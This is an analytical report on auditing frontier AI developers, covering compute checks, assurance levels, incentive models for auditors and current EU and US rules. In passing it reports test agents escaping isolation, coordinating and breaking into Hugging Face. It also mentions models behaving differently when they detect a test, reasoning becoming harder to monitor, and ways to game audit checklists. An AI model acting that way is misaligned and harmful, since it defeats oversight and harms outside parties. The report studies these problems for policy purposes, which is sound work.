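| Limit | Set by law | None, though a high rate attracts inspectors | Often a threshold that the developer wrote |
| Independent check | Satellites | Hospital and compensation records | Outside testers, usually with access that the developer grants |

### What an auditor can check at an AI developer

Computing power is an AI developer's closest equivalent to an emission. Its unit is the operation, a single step of arithmetic, and an auditor can estimate the total for a training run from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips that each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor can use purchase records and data-centre logs to confirm a training run that the developer has declared.

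Confirming that a developer has reported all the compute it used is much harder than checking the uses it did report. Brundage and colleagues call this work compute accounting, and expect that auditors will often have to take the developer's word for it in all but the deepest audits. Total compute is also an imperfect guide to danger, because small models can be capable, as OpenAI's o1-mini was.

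An auditor can ask for a developer's safety framework, release checklists and records of who approved each release. These documents are easy to read, but they show what the developer promised and what its staff wrote down, not what they did. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Interviews in several departments can reveal that staff routinely fill in the checklist after the release.

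To find out whether the developer ran a particular test, an auditor needs the original logs and enough access to repeat a sample of the tests. The auditor also has to confirm that the developer tested the same model it released. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures of the two models. If everything matches, the auditor knows the test took place and the developer reported it honestly. The test may still have been too easy to reveal a dangerous ability, and the auditor hasn't checked the tests outside the sample.

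It is harder to verify that a safeguard works, because a single successful attack proves that it has a flaw, but an auditor can't prove that it has none, however many attacks fail. Suppose an auditor tries 3,000 times to get past a filter that blocks help with weapons, and never succeeds. If the filter let through one attempt in 1,000, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of blocking all 3,000, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But if users made a million attempts a day, up to 1,000 could still get through each day.

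The calculation also covers only the kinds of attempt the auditor thought of, on the version of the system the auditor tested. Someone who steals the model weights can run the model without the filter.

The hardest and most important question is whether the model is safe. To answer it, an auditor would need to know what the model can do, what it tends to do without being asked, and whether the developer's controls would hold wherever people use it. Some developers present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. An auditor can check the steps but may not be able to tell whether a danger is missing from the argument.

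A correct finding about one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may examine a well-controlled flagship product while the company or a particular customer uses a riskier model. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat might still help with them when software splits the work into many small steps. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess whole companies, including their computing hardware and how they make decisions.

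### Four levels of assurance

The table describes the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose. They call the cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | Problems it can find | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with some safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documentation | Differences between documents and practice, anything the developer hides |
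| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, $1 million or more | Some of the system's internal workings, test logs, incident records, interviews across the company | Negligence, selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, and the right to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
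| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Inspections at short notice, several independent audit teams, tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the two lower levels, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a developer that cheated as carefully as Volkswagen did could pass both. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and governments soon started investing heavily in the necessary methods. Until then, a regulator that grants relief based on an audit has to rely partly on the developer's honesty.

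Money is probably not the main obstacle to auditing AI developers. According to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper on how AI could automate regulatory compliance, a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. A $1 million audit would have added about 1 percent to that cost. Access and expertise are scarcer than money. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit work that none of its members understand.

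Companies may also refuse access to protect trade secrets or national security. Auditors could do the most sensitive work on company premises, or see some material only in summary. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. A developer should not be able to earn inspection relief by keeping auditors away from its weakest areas.

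### Harms too rare to count

Because the worst harms from AI are so rare, a clean record proves little. Suppose that five developers each work for two years without a catastrophe, which makes ten developer-years. If every developer has the same chance *p* of causing one in a year, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰

When the annual risk *p* is 26 percent, the chance of ten clean developer-years is still about 5 percent. Ten clean developer-years therefore cannot rule out an annual risk as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a risk above 1 percent would take about 300 clean developer-years, or 30 years for an industry of ten developers.

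Learning whether a practice reduces the risk would be harder still. If five developers adopted a practice that halved their annual chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, while five others stayed at 2 percent, a regulator comparing the two groups after ten years would have a 22 percent chance of finding no catastrophe in either. The chance that the adopters had had fewer catastrophes would be only about 47 percent, so the comparison would more often than not fail to show that the practice works.

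Near misses are more common than accidents, and a regulator could learn more from them. But most happen inside the company, so a regulator would have to count them from company reports, much as OSHA does with injuries, and companies may prefer not to report them.

### Moving models and home-made standards

A factory's chimney usually stays the same between inspections, but frontier AI developers release a major model about every 110 days, according to a figure cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). At that pace, about three new models appear between annual audits. A developer can also change a system's behavior without releasing a new model, by connecting the system to another tool or loosening a filter.

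Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check most often what changes fastest. Auditors would examine a company's decision-making once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated tools to watch for changes in deployed systems. They would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. A developer whose tests had earned it two years of relief could lose that relief as soon as it released a model the tests did not cover.

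The standards come partly from the firms. Krywko reports that there is still no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers make many judgements that look technical but are really choices about how much risk to accept. Two of its examples come from OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it. OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and treated its alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main safeguard.

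Martino Lena considers such choices defensible, but objects that regulators cannot easily recognise them as choices or compare them between companies. She proposes that the regulator keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make these choices. Developers would still decide for themselves, but an auditor could ask two of them the same question. This would be a modest step towards the common measure that pollution inspectors already have.

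Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result does not guarantee the same behaviour in ordinary use.

### What the incidents of 2026 exposed

Some tests in 2026 went very differently from what developers had planned. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on California's frontier AI law, notes that models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

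The agents would have appeared isolated to an auditor who relied on a description of the test. Someone had to examine what they did during the run to discover that they were not. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. Even an honest developer's incident reports can't include what the developer has not yet noticed.

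Outsiders learn only about failures that someone detects and discloses, so the incident does not show how often such failures happen. The test revealed something important about what the agents could do, so the incident does not show that testing is a bad practice, but the test also harmed an outside company. A regulator that gives developers credit for testing dangerous abilities should therefore check how they contain the tests as well as whether they run them.

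### When looking safe is cheaper than being safe

A developer that wants inspection relief can adopt a practice properly or only symbolically. Let *c* be the cost of real adoption, *s* the cost of symbolic adoption, *R* the value of the reward, and *q* the chance that a symbolic adopter passes the check. If a real adopter always passes, it gains *R* − *c*, while a symbolic adopter gains *qR* − *s* on average. Real adoption is at least as profitable when

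*R* ≥ (*c* − *s*) / (1 − *q*)

Suppose that real adoption costs 10 and symbolic adoption costs 2.

| Chance that a symbolic adopter passes | Reward needed for real adoption to match symbolic adoption |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 40 |

With the strictest check, the reward has to be at least 10, because real adoption costs the developer 10. A reward of 8.9 would make real adoption no worse than symbolic adoption, but the developer would do better to adopt nothing. With the weaker checks, deterring symbolic adoption takes a reward of more than 10.

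The required reward rises steeply as checks get worse. Before Gujarat reformed how auditors were chosen and paid, auditors there passed at least 52 of every 59 plants that broke the particulate limit, so *q* was about 0.88. At that rate, the reward in this example would have to be about 67.

The required reward rises further if the check sometimes fails careful developers. If a real adopter passes with probability *r*, the denominator becomes *r* − *q*. With *r* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.8, the required reward doubles from 40 to 80. Auditors can't solve this by becoming more suspicious of everyone, because that lowers both *r* and *q*.

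Penalties can replace part of the reward. If every developer that fails the check pays a penalty *P*, and real adopters always pass, the condition becomes

*R* + *P* ≥ (*c* − *s*) / (1 − *q*)

With *q* at 0.8, a reward of 10 and a penalty of 30 would be enough. But a regulator can impose a large penalty only if it can prove that the adoption was symbolic, and a developer can often claim that it tried in good faith but the science is immature.

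The cost estimates for each level give a rough idea of what audit relief would be worth. Suppose a developer pays for its own audits, and the regulator replaces a $1 million audit at AAL-2 with a $450,000 audit at AAL-1. The developer saves $550,000, plus some staff time. If symbolic adopters have an even chance of passing, the fee savings alone would make real adoption the better choice only if it cost at most $275,000 more than symbolic adoption, and securing model weights could easily cost more than that.

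The shallower audit is also easier to fool. If moving from AAL-2 to AAL-1 raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.8, the developer in the table would need a reward of 40 instead of 16 to keep the practice going. Relief that makes audits shallower therefore makes developers more tempted to let the practice lapse, which is another reason to give relief by spacing deep audits further apart, while still reviewing each major release.

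The auditors' independence also affects *q*. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He would let Anthropic redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Such evaluators would see much more than visitors could. But Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day may come to identify with them. Embedding evaluators could therefore lower *q* by giving them better evidence or raise it by making them more sympathetic to the company.

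### Practices that auditors can check well

Some safety practices are much easier to verify than the safety of a model. An auditor can check the security of model weights by examining who has permission to copy them, reviewing the access logs and hiring specialists to try to steal the weights. Gomez and colleagues point out that existing skills in auditing computer security transfer well to this work. They also judge that its conclusions stay valid longer than conclusions about a model's behaviour, because access controls and monitoring systems change more slowly. Conclusions about a company's governance, such as who can stop a release, stay valid longest.

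Even good security results have limits. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies, and that a company can protect its public product well while leaving its internal systems exposed. A test in which hired specialists attempt a theft may not show whether a foreign intelligence service could succeed. But an auditor can reliably find many ordinary weaknesses, such as former employees who still have access.

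Auditors can also check incident reporting by comparing a developer's reports with its internal logs and with complaints from customers or other outsiders. They could estimate the total number of incidents with the method used for the Michigan amputations. If a developer reports 20 incidents, outsiders report 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, so the developer has reported two-thirds. This assumes that the two lists are independent, but serious incidents are more likely to be on both, which would make the estimate too low. Even a rough estimate would still be better than the developer's count alone.

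A developer's record under other laws is also evidence, and the developer cannot easily stage it for an inspection. The Center for Progressive Reform article on OSHA's inspections reports that inspectors found conditions more than five times worse, judging by the penalties, at workplaces that often broke EPA rules than at those the EPA had never inspected. An AI regulator could look at a developer's record on data protection or cybersecurity, but there are too few developers to test how well these records predict safety.

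AI may also make checking cheaper. *Automated Compliance* describes how future AI systems could test other models, monitor for incidents and prepare reports for regulators. These systems could not guard a data centre, replace tests that need human judgement or shorten a legally required waiting period. If automation cut the cost of real adoption from 10 to 6 and nothing else changed, the reward needed at a *q* of 0.5 would fall from 16 to 8.

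A developer could use the same tools to write convincing safety documents while doing nothing else for safety. If the tools also reduced the cost of symbolic adoption from 2 to 0.5, the required reward would be 11. To benefit from automation, a regulator would therefore have to give credit for evidence that is hard to fake, such as access logs that an outside body has secured against tampering, and give less credit than before for well-written documents.

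## Models of audits for AI developers

Auditors will look for hard-to-fake evidence only if someone gives them an incentive to. Researchers have begun to model mathematically how AI developers respond to audits and safety rules, and in a few of these models the auditors also respond to incentives.

### Why the auditor's incentives matter

In the standard inspection game, an auditor and a firm each choose without seeing the other's choice. Suppose that a violation saves a developer 8 but brings a penalty of 20 if an audit catches it. An audit costs the auditor 2, always finds a violation, and is worth 10 to the auditor when it does. The developer would always violate if it were never audited, but would comply if it were always audited, and the audits would then be wasted. Both therefore choose partly at random. The auditor audits 40 percent of the time, which makes the expected penalty equal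 to the saving, and the developer violates 20 percent of the time, which makes the expected value of an audit equal to its cost.

If the penalty doubles to 40, the auditor needs to audit only 20 percent of the time, and the developer still violates 20 percent of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" when one AI system checks another's work. It notes that in laboratory experiments with people, higher penalties reduced inspections, as predicted, but also deterred violations more than the theory predicts. A regulator can avoid the paradox by committing to an audit rate in advance, as Harrington's regulator does. If the auditor in the example had to audit half the time, the developer would never violate. Private auditors make no such commitment, so how thoroughly they audit depends on what they earn.

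### Bounties that dry up the market

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a market of 50 private auditors and 50 AI companies. The government requires every company to use an auditor but can't tell good auditors from poor ones. In the main version of the model, a good auditor catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time and a poor one never does. Good auditing needs expensive tools and staff, so it earns an auditor 1 unit less than poor auditing. Auditors choose their quality, and companies see that choice before deciding how safe to be.

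In the model, companies race to release new AI capabilities. In one set of illustrative numbers, a company that skips safety work is 1.5 times as fast but has a 60 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Under the model's formulas, two safe companies earn 49 each and two unsafe ones earn 30 each. Without effective audits, a safe company racing an unsafe one loses 1, because it pays for safety work and then loses the race. A good auditor often catches the unsafe rival and slows it to half the speed of a safe company. The safe company can then expect to earn 39, compared with about 25 at most if it were unsafe too. Companies therefore learn to be safe under good auditors and unsafe under poor ones.

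The government wants more good auditors. A flat payment to every auditor would not help, because poor auditors would collect it too. Only good auditors could earn a bounty for each unsafe company caught, but they would stop earning it once companies became safe. Suppose the bounty is 2. While companies are unsafe, a good auditor expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in bounties, which more than covers the extra cost of 1 for its expensive tools. When companies see that the auditor is good, they become safe, so the auditor has nobody to catch and loses 1. It then gives up the tools, and the companies become unsafe again.

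Bova and colleagues call such bounties "adversarial incentives". A larger bounty doesn't help, because an auditor collects nothing from companies it has deterred. This result can be derived without simulation, by working backwards from how companies respond to the auditor's choice. It assumes that companies can recognise a good auditor before they decide how to behave. That seems realistic for AI developers, which would know what access an auditor had asked for and which tests it could run.

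Bounties also give auditors a reason to exaggerate or invent violations. Rating auditors by how many violations they find would have the same faults if good ratings brought them more work. Bug bounties that technology companies pay to outside researchers are different, because the companies offer them voluntarily and are not punished for the flaws that the researchers find.

### Paying auditors unless they miss something

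Under the paper's "vigilant incentives", the government pays every auditor and takes the money back if it discovers the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table shows an auditor's net earnings when the bounty or payment is 1.2, the paper's main setting.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant payment, good auditor | Vigilant payment, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
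| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

At this size, the bounty wouldn't cover the cost of good auditing even if companies never adapted. The vigilant payment makes good auditing pay when companies adapt to their auditor, because the auditor keeps its money for having deterred them. If *k* is the extra cost of good auditing and *p* is the chance that a poor auditor catches an unsafe company, good auditing pays when the payment *g* satisfies

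*g* > *k* / (1 − *p*²)

When *k* is 1, the payment must exceed 1 if poor auditors catch no unsafe companies, and about 1.1 if they catch 30 percent of them.

As the bottom row of the table shows, the scheme is weak when companies are safe whoever audits them, because a poor auditor keeps the whole payment and saves the cost of good tools. Auditors then become complacent, and some companies eventually notice. Bova and colleagues simulated auditors and companies that copy their more successful peers, and found that vigilant payments greatly reduced unsafe behaviour but that some auditors repeatedly became complacent again. Paying even 20 percent of the money as bounties eliminated the benefit. Unlike the formula, these findings come from simulations whose parameters the researchers chose.

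The reform in Gujarat used a similar principle. It paid auditors a fixed fee, and later a bonus for accuracy, rather than a reward for finding polluters.

### A government that has to notice

In the model, the government always finds out when an auditor has missed an unsafe company. If it discovered only a quarter of these failures, a poor auditor would usually keep its money, and by a simple extension of the model the payment would have to exceed 4 instead of 1. If a harm is rare or takes years to appear, the government might discover so few failures that no affordable payment would be enough. Bova and colleagues accept that the scheme needs a government that closely monitors AI companies itself.

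Governments also need a reason to keep monitoring. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) simulates a regulator that chooses whether to oversee AI companies, and finds that the regulator oversees them more often when neglect would damage its reputation more.

A government that can monitor companies well could inspect them directly. Bova and colleagues model a public regulator with the same detection rate as a good auditor. This regulator deters unsafe behaviour wherever society would want companies to be safe, without the cycles of complacency. They still prefer private auditors, because the regulator also slows companies down when risks are low and speed is valuable, whereas private auditors stop investing in good tools where these deter nobody. But they find that overregulation is no longer an important concern once AI can do enough harm to outsiders.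 Their model therefore gives little reason to prefer private auditors to public inspectors for catastrophic risks.

### Safety rules that everyone obeys

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models regulation without auditors. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it, for example for medical use. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety, and both companies either meet it or leave the market.

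Suppose that the developer and the specialist each get half of the revenue, which equals the product's safety level. Each company's safety work costs the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to ensure that the product reaches at least 0.38. The developer knows that the specialist will have to meet this requirement even if the developer adds nothing, so it stops investing in safety. The specialist adds only the required 0.38, and safety falls by about a quarter. The developer earns slightly more than before, while the specialist loses three-quarters of its profit.

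Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives each company a share, some weak rule of this kind backfires. The proof assumes quadratic costs and that the companies choose only safety. When they also choose performance, the evidence comes from numerical calculations. Rules for both companies can work much better. In the example, requiring a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product would double safety and raise each company's profit by a third, because each could rely on the other to do its part.

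Whether minimum standards backfire depends on how the model represents the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition between several specialists and a more detailed account of bargaining and safety costs, and finds that minimum standards for either the developer or the specialists increase investment in safety. But strict standards reduce profits and might drive the developer out of the market. The model covers everyday failures such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

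Perfect enforcement matters here because if a regulator set standards for both companies but could not check the developer's work, the rule would in practice bind only the specialist. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, regulating only the specialist can backfire.

### Checklists that two bad models can pass

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) allows for imperfect audits. In its model, the regulator faces a single provider and can only query the provider's AI model, so it has to rely on a limited sample of answers. To attract compliant providers to the market and keep others out, the regulator charges an entry fee and grants a licence whose value depends on the test results. If the fee is 15 and a pass is worth 250, a non-compliant provider with less than a 6 percent chance of passing would expect to lose money and would not apply.

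They prove that such a scheme can separate all good providers from all bad ones only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. In practice, the main requirement is that any random mixture of failing models must also fail. Checklists usually break this requirement. Suppose a model must refuse more than 80 percent of dangerous requests about hacking and more than 80 percent of those about weapons. One model refuses all the hacking requests but only 70 percent of the weapons requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two at random will refuse 85 percent of each kind and pass, without improving either model.

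The regulator could use a weighted average of the scores instead, since a mixture can't have a better average than the best model in it. But a developer could then use strong safeguards against hacking to make up for weak ones against weapons. The regulator could also fail anything that might be a mixture of bad models, but it would then fail some compliant developers.

These difficulties arise partly because the regulator can't look inside the company. With deeper access, an auditor might see that the provider was switching between two models. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

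### Prizes for exceeding the standard

A regulator could also reward developers for doing more than the minimum. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a contest in which a regulator scores each developer's model and bars any that fall below a threshold. The regulator then pairs the rest at random, and the higher scorer in each pair wins a prize such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers have also spent money on their models. A regulator could also offer lighter inspection as the prize.

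Bornstein and colleagues derive equilibria in which developers exceed the threshold. In their experiments, the contest raised compliance by 20 percent and participation by 15 percent compared with simpler schemes. The theory assumes that the regulator and the developers test on the same kind of data, and that spending more always produces a more compliant model, which rules out symbolic adoption. If raising the score cost less than making the model safer, the contest would encourage developers to raise only the score.

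*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when developers optimise for test scores. The simulation includes six developers, an organisation that tests models, a regulator, investors, the media and 51 groups of customers. Keeping the test questions and their weights secret narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most tests, but widened it on a few. The researchers set the parameters by hand and describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses. The simulated regulator responds to incidents with escalating measures, but the experiment varied only the secrecy of the tests, so it provides no evidence about the effects of escalation.

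### A handful of developers

Many of these results could change in an industry with only five to ten frontier developers. When Bova and colleagues reduced the number of companies from 50 to about 10, companies behaved more erratically, there were fewer good auditors where they were most needed, and vigilant payments reduced risk less. Reducing the number of auditors made no difference, though the model leaves out competition between them. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which derives the best audit policies for a different setting, leaves open whether its guarantees hold for a finite number of companies or for audits that are sometimes wrong.

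A regulator with so few firms can inspect all of them every year. The threat in Harrington's model, more frequent inspection, then loses most of its force, and the regulator has to threaten deeper audits instead. Depth also finds more for the same effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and spots a faulty one 80 percent of the time when checking it. The chance of finding a given fault is

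1 − (1 − *d* × *m* / *n*)^*c*

where *d* is the detection rate, *m* of the *n* controls get checked, and *c* is the number of audits. One audit finds the fault 32 percent of the time, and three find it 69 percent of the time. By the same formula, a single audit of all 20 controls would find it 80 percent of the time, with 20 checks instead of 24.

The formula treats each audit as an independent chance to find the fault. But if an auditor misses the fault because the developer won't give access to the relevant system, repeating the audit won't help, so access matters even more than the formula implies.

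In *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), an auditor checks whether a company has removed people's data from a trained model and chooses how intensively to inspect. A more intensive inspection costs more but is more likely to detect a failure. The paper assumes that the auditor knows the model's relevant characteristics and how much data the company had to remove. A regulator could learn such details more easily about five developers than about thousands of firms.

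Statistical targeting isn't feasible for AI developers, because auditing ten of them once a year would take 800 years to produce as many cases as Johnson and colleagues used to train their models.

Rankings also become less reliable when there are only a few developers. Suppose that two developers deserve safety scores of 82 and 80, and that each audit score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The worse developer would score higher about 39 percent of the time. Such errors would largely average out among thousands of factories, but with so few developers, a single error could decide which company gets relief. The developers could also agree to do only the minimum, so that none has to spend money to outscore the others.

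Developers that are racing each other may care more about how long an audit takes than about what it costs. In the main version of Bova and colleagues' model, safety work costs a company 1, while an even chance of winning the race is worth 50. If waiting for an audit cut that chance from 50 to 45 percent, the company would lose 5, five times the cost of its safety work. Faster approval could therefore be a much stronger reward than cheaper audits, but it would give auditors less time to find a problem. If all developers had to wait equally long, none would fall behind the others, but that is hard to arrange across borders, and Bova and colleagues doubt that large economies would enforce rules that put them behind their rivals.

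## How current AI rules and proposals vary scrutiny

Large economies have begun to regulate frontier developers, but most of their rules treat every large developer alike. The EU comes closest to incentive-based inspection, because it has announced that it will enforce its rules differently for developers that sign a voluntary code. California instead offers audited developers some help in court. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

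| Regime | What changes a developer's scrutiny | Who checks | What a developer can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice (enforcement began August 2026) | The model's risk, signing the code, missing documents, incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and access to the market |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Nothing, as all large developers have the same duties | State officials, from published frameworks and incident reports | Civil penalties |
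| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | The developer's own choice to have an audit | Private auditors on a state register | Some help in court |
| Illinois SB 315 (in force from January 2027) | Nothing, as every large developer gets the same audit | Independent auditors | A good audit report |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Nothing, though repeat violations carry a higher maximum fine | A new state office and a university centre | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
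| White House accord (September 2026) | Nothing | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board | Nothing in law |
| Australia's plan (November 2026) | Undecided | A new regulator and independent evaluators | "Significant penalties", amount undecided |

### The European offer

The EU's AI Act places more duties on providers of more hazardous models. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model, the versatile kind behind chatbots and AI agents, must keep certain documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training material. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission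 could not investigate or fine providers for breaches until 2 August 2026.

In July 2025, the European Commission published *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code that independent experts prepared. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A company that signs the code can prove that it obeys the EU's AI Act by showing that it follows the code.

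In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, which offers them "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". In its published answers to questions about signing, the Commission says that companies that do not sign must report the measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. These companies may also receive "a larger number of requests for information" and more requests for access to test their models, at any stage of a model's life. The Commission explains that it will know less about how they comply.

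This announced difference in audit intensity depends on a developer's conduct, but it is vague. The Commission doesn't say how many requests or tests signatories or non-signatories should expect, so a developer can't work out how much signing would save. Suppose a company outside the code had to answer five requests a year and a signatory only two, at €200,000 each in lawyers' and engineers' time. Signing would then save €600,000 a year, which would not pay for much new safety work. The saving may not need to, because the Act binds both companies anyway. It only has to cover the extra cost of complying through the code rather than by the company's own method.

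A company gets relief when it signs the code, before anyone checks its compliance, as in OSHA's 1997 offer. The Commission said it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, since some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time. A company can leave the code at any time, or opt out of a chapter and lose the benefit of signing for that chapter alone. Unlike OSHA's offer, which a court struck down partly for demanding more than the law did, the code sets out ways to meet existing duties.

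The Commission's answers explain how a company can withdraw, but not when the AI Office would stop treating a negligent signatory as a signatory. In Harrington's model, the threat of that demotion is the main incentive to comply. Here, the fine would have to provide that incentive. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, a thousand times what it saved in the example by signing.

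### Who signed

By September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta had not signed, as *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that July. The Chinese developer DeepSeek isn't on the list either.

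Most of the leading American developers therefore accepted at least the safety chapter. This is weak evidence that the offer spread good practices. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so signing may have required little extra work from them. Signing also brings benefits besides lighter enforcement, including a place on a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. xAI's decision not to accept all three chapters is more informative, because the company would probably have accepted them all if lighter enforcement were worth a great deal.

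### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent companies formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered model security, independent outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

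The office chose those 30 companies by their conduct, since they had left out a required practice and had not come forward to discuss it. Anyone can check within minutes whether a company has published a summary, but judging whether its safeguards work can take months. If the AI Office continues to select companies by what is easy to see, developers will learn to keep their paperwork in order. Outsiders also can't tell whether signatories received fewer of the safety questions than other developers, as the offer implied they would.

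In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the office also took risk into account, requiring providers of the riskiest models to answer additional questions. His firm represents model providers, and he describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. He adds that the office has since opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. These channels could alert the office to lapses at developers it seldom questions.

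*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details of their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies have signed the code, so signing evidently doesn't exempt a developer from questions after an incident.

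All the steps reported by early December were requests for information. Under the Act, the office can fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer, and can test the model itself if the answers are not enough. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several organisations urged EU leaders to use all their powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, monitoring a signatory's adherence to the code would largely consist of reading its documents.

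Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that pressed for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months "are likely to set the tone for years". Paper mills reduced their violations after a single fine in their state, which supports her view. But fining American technology companies is politically risky. After the EU announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, President Trump warned the EU of "a very big price". A developer that expects the Commission to hesitate will give much less weight to the €600 million fine and to the smaller benefits of signing.

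### California's reward in court

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the state's Attorney General enforce civil penalties (California Governor's Office, 2025). *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and uses the evidence they disclose to check their claims and write better rules later.

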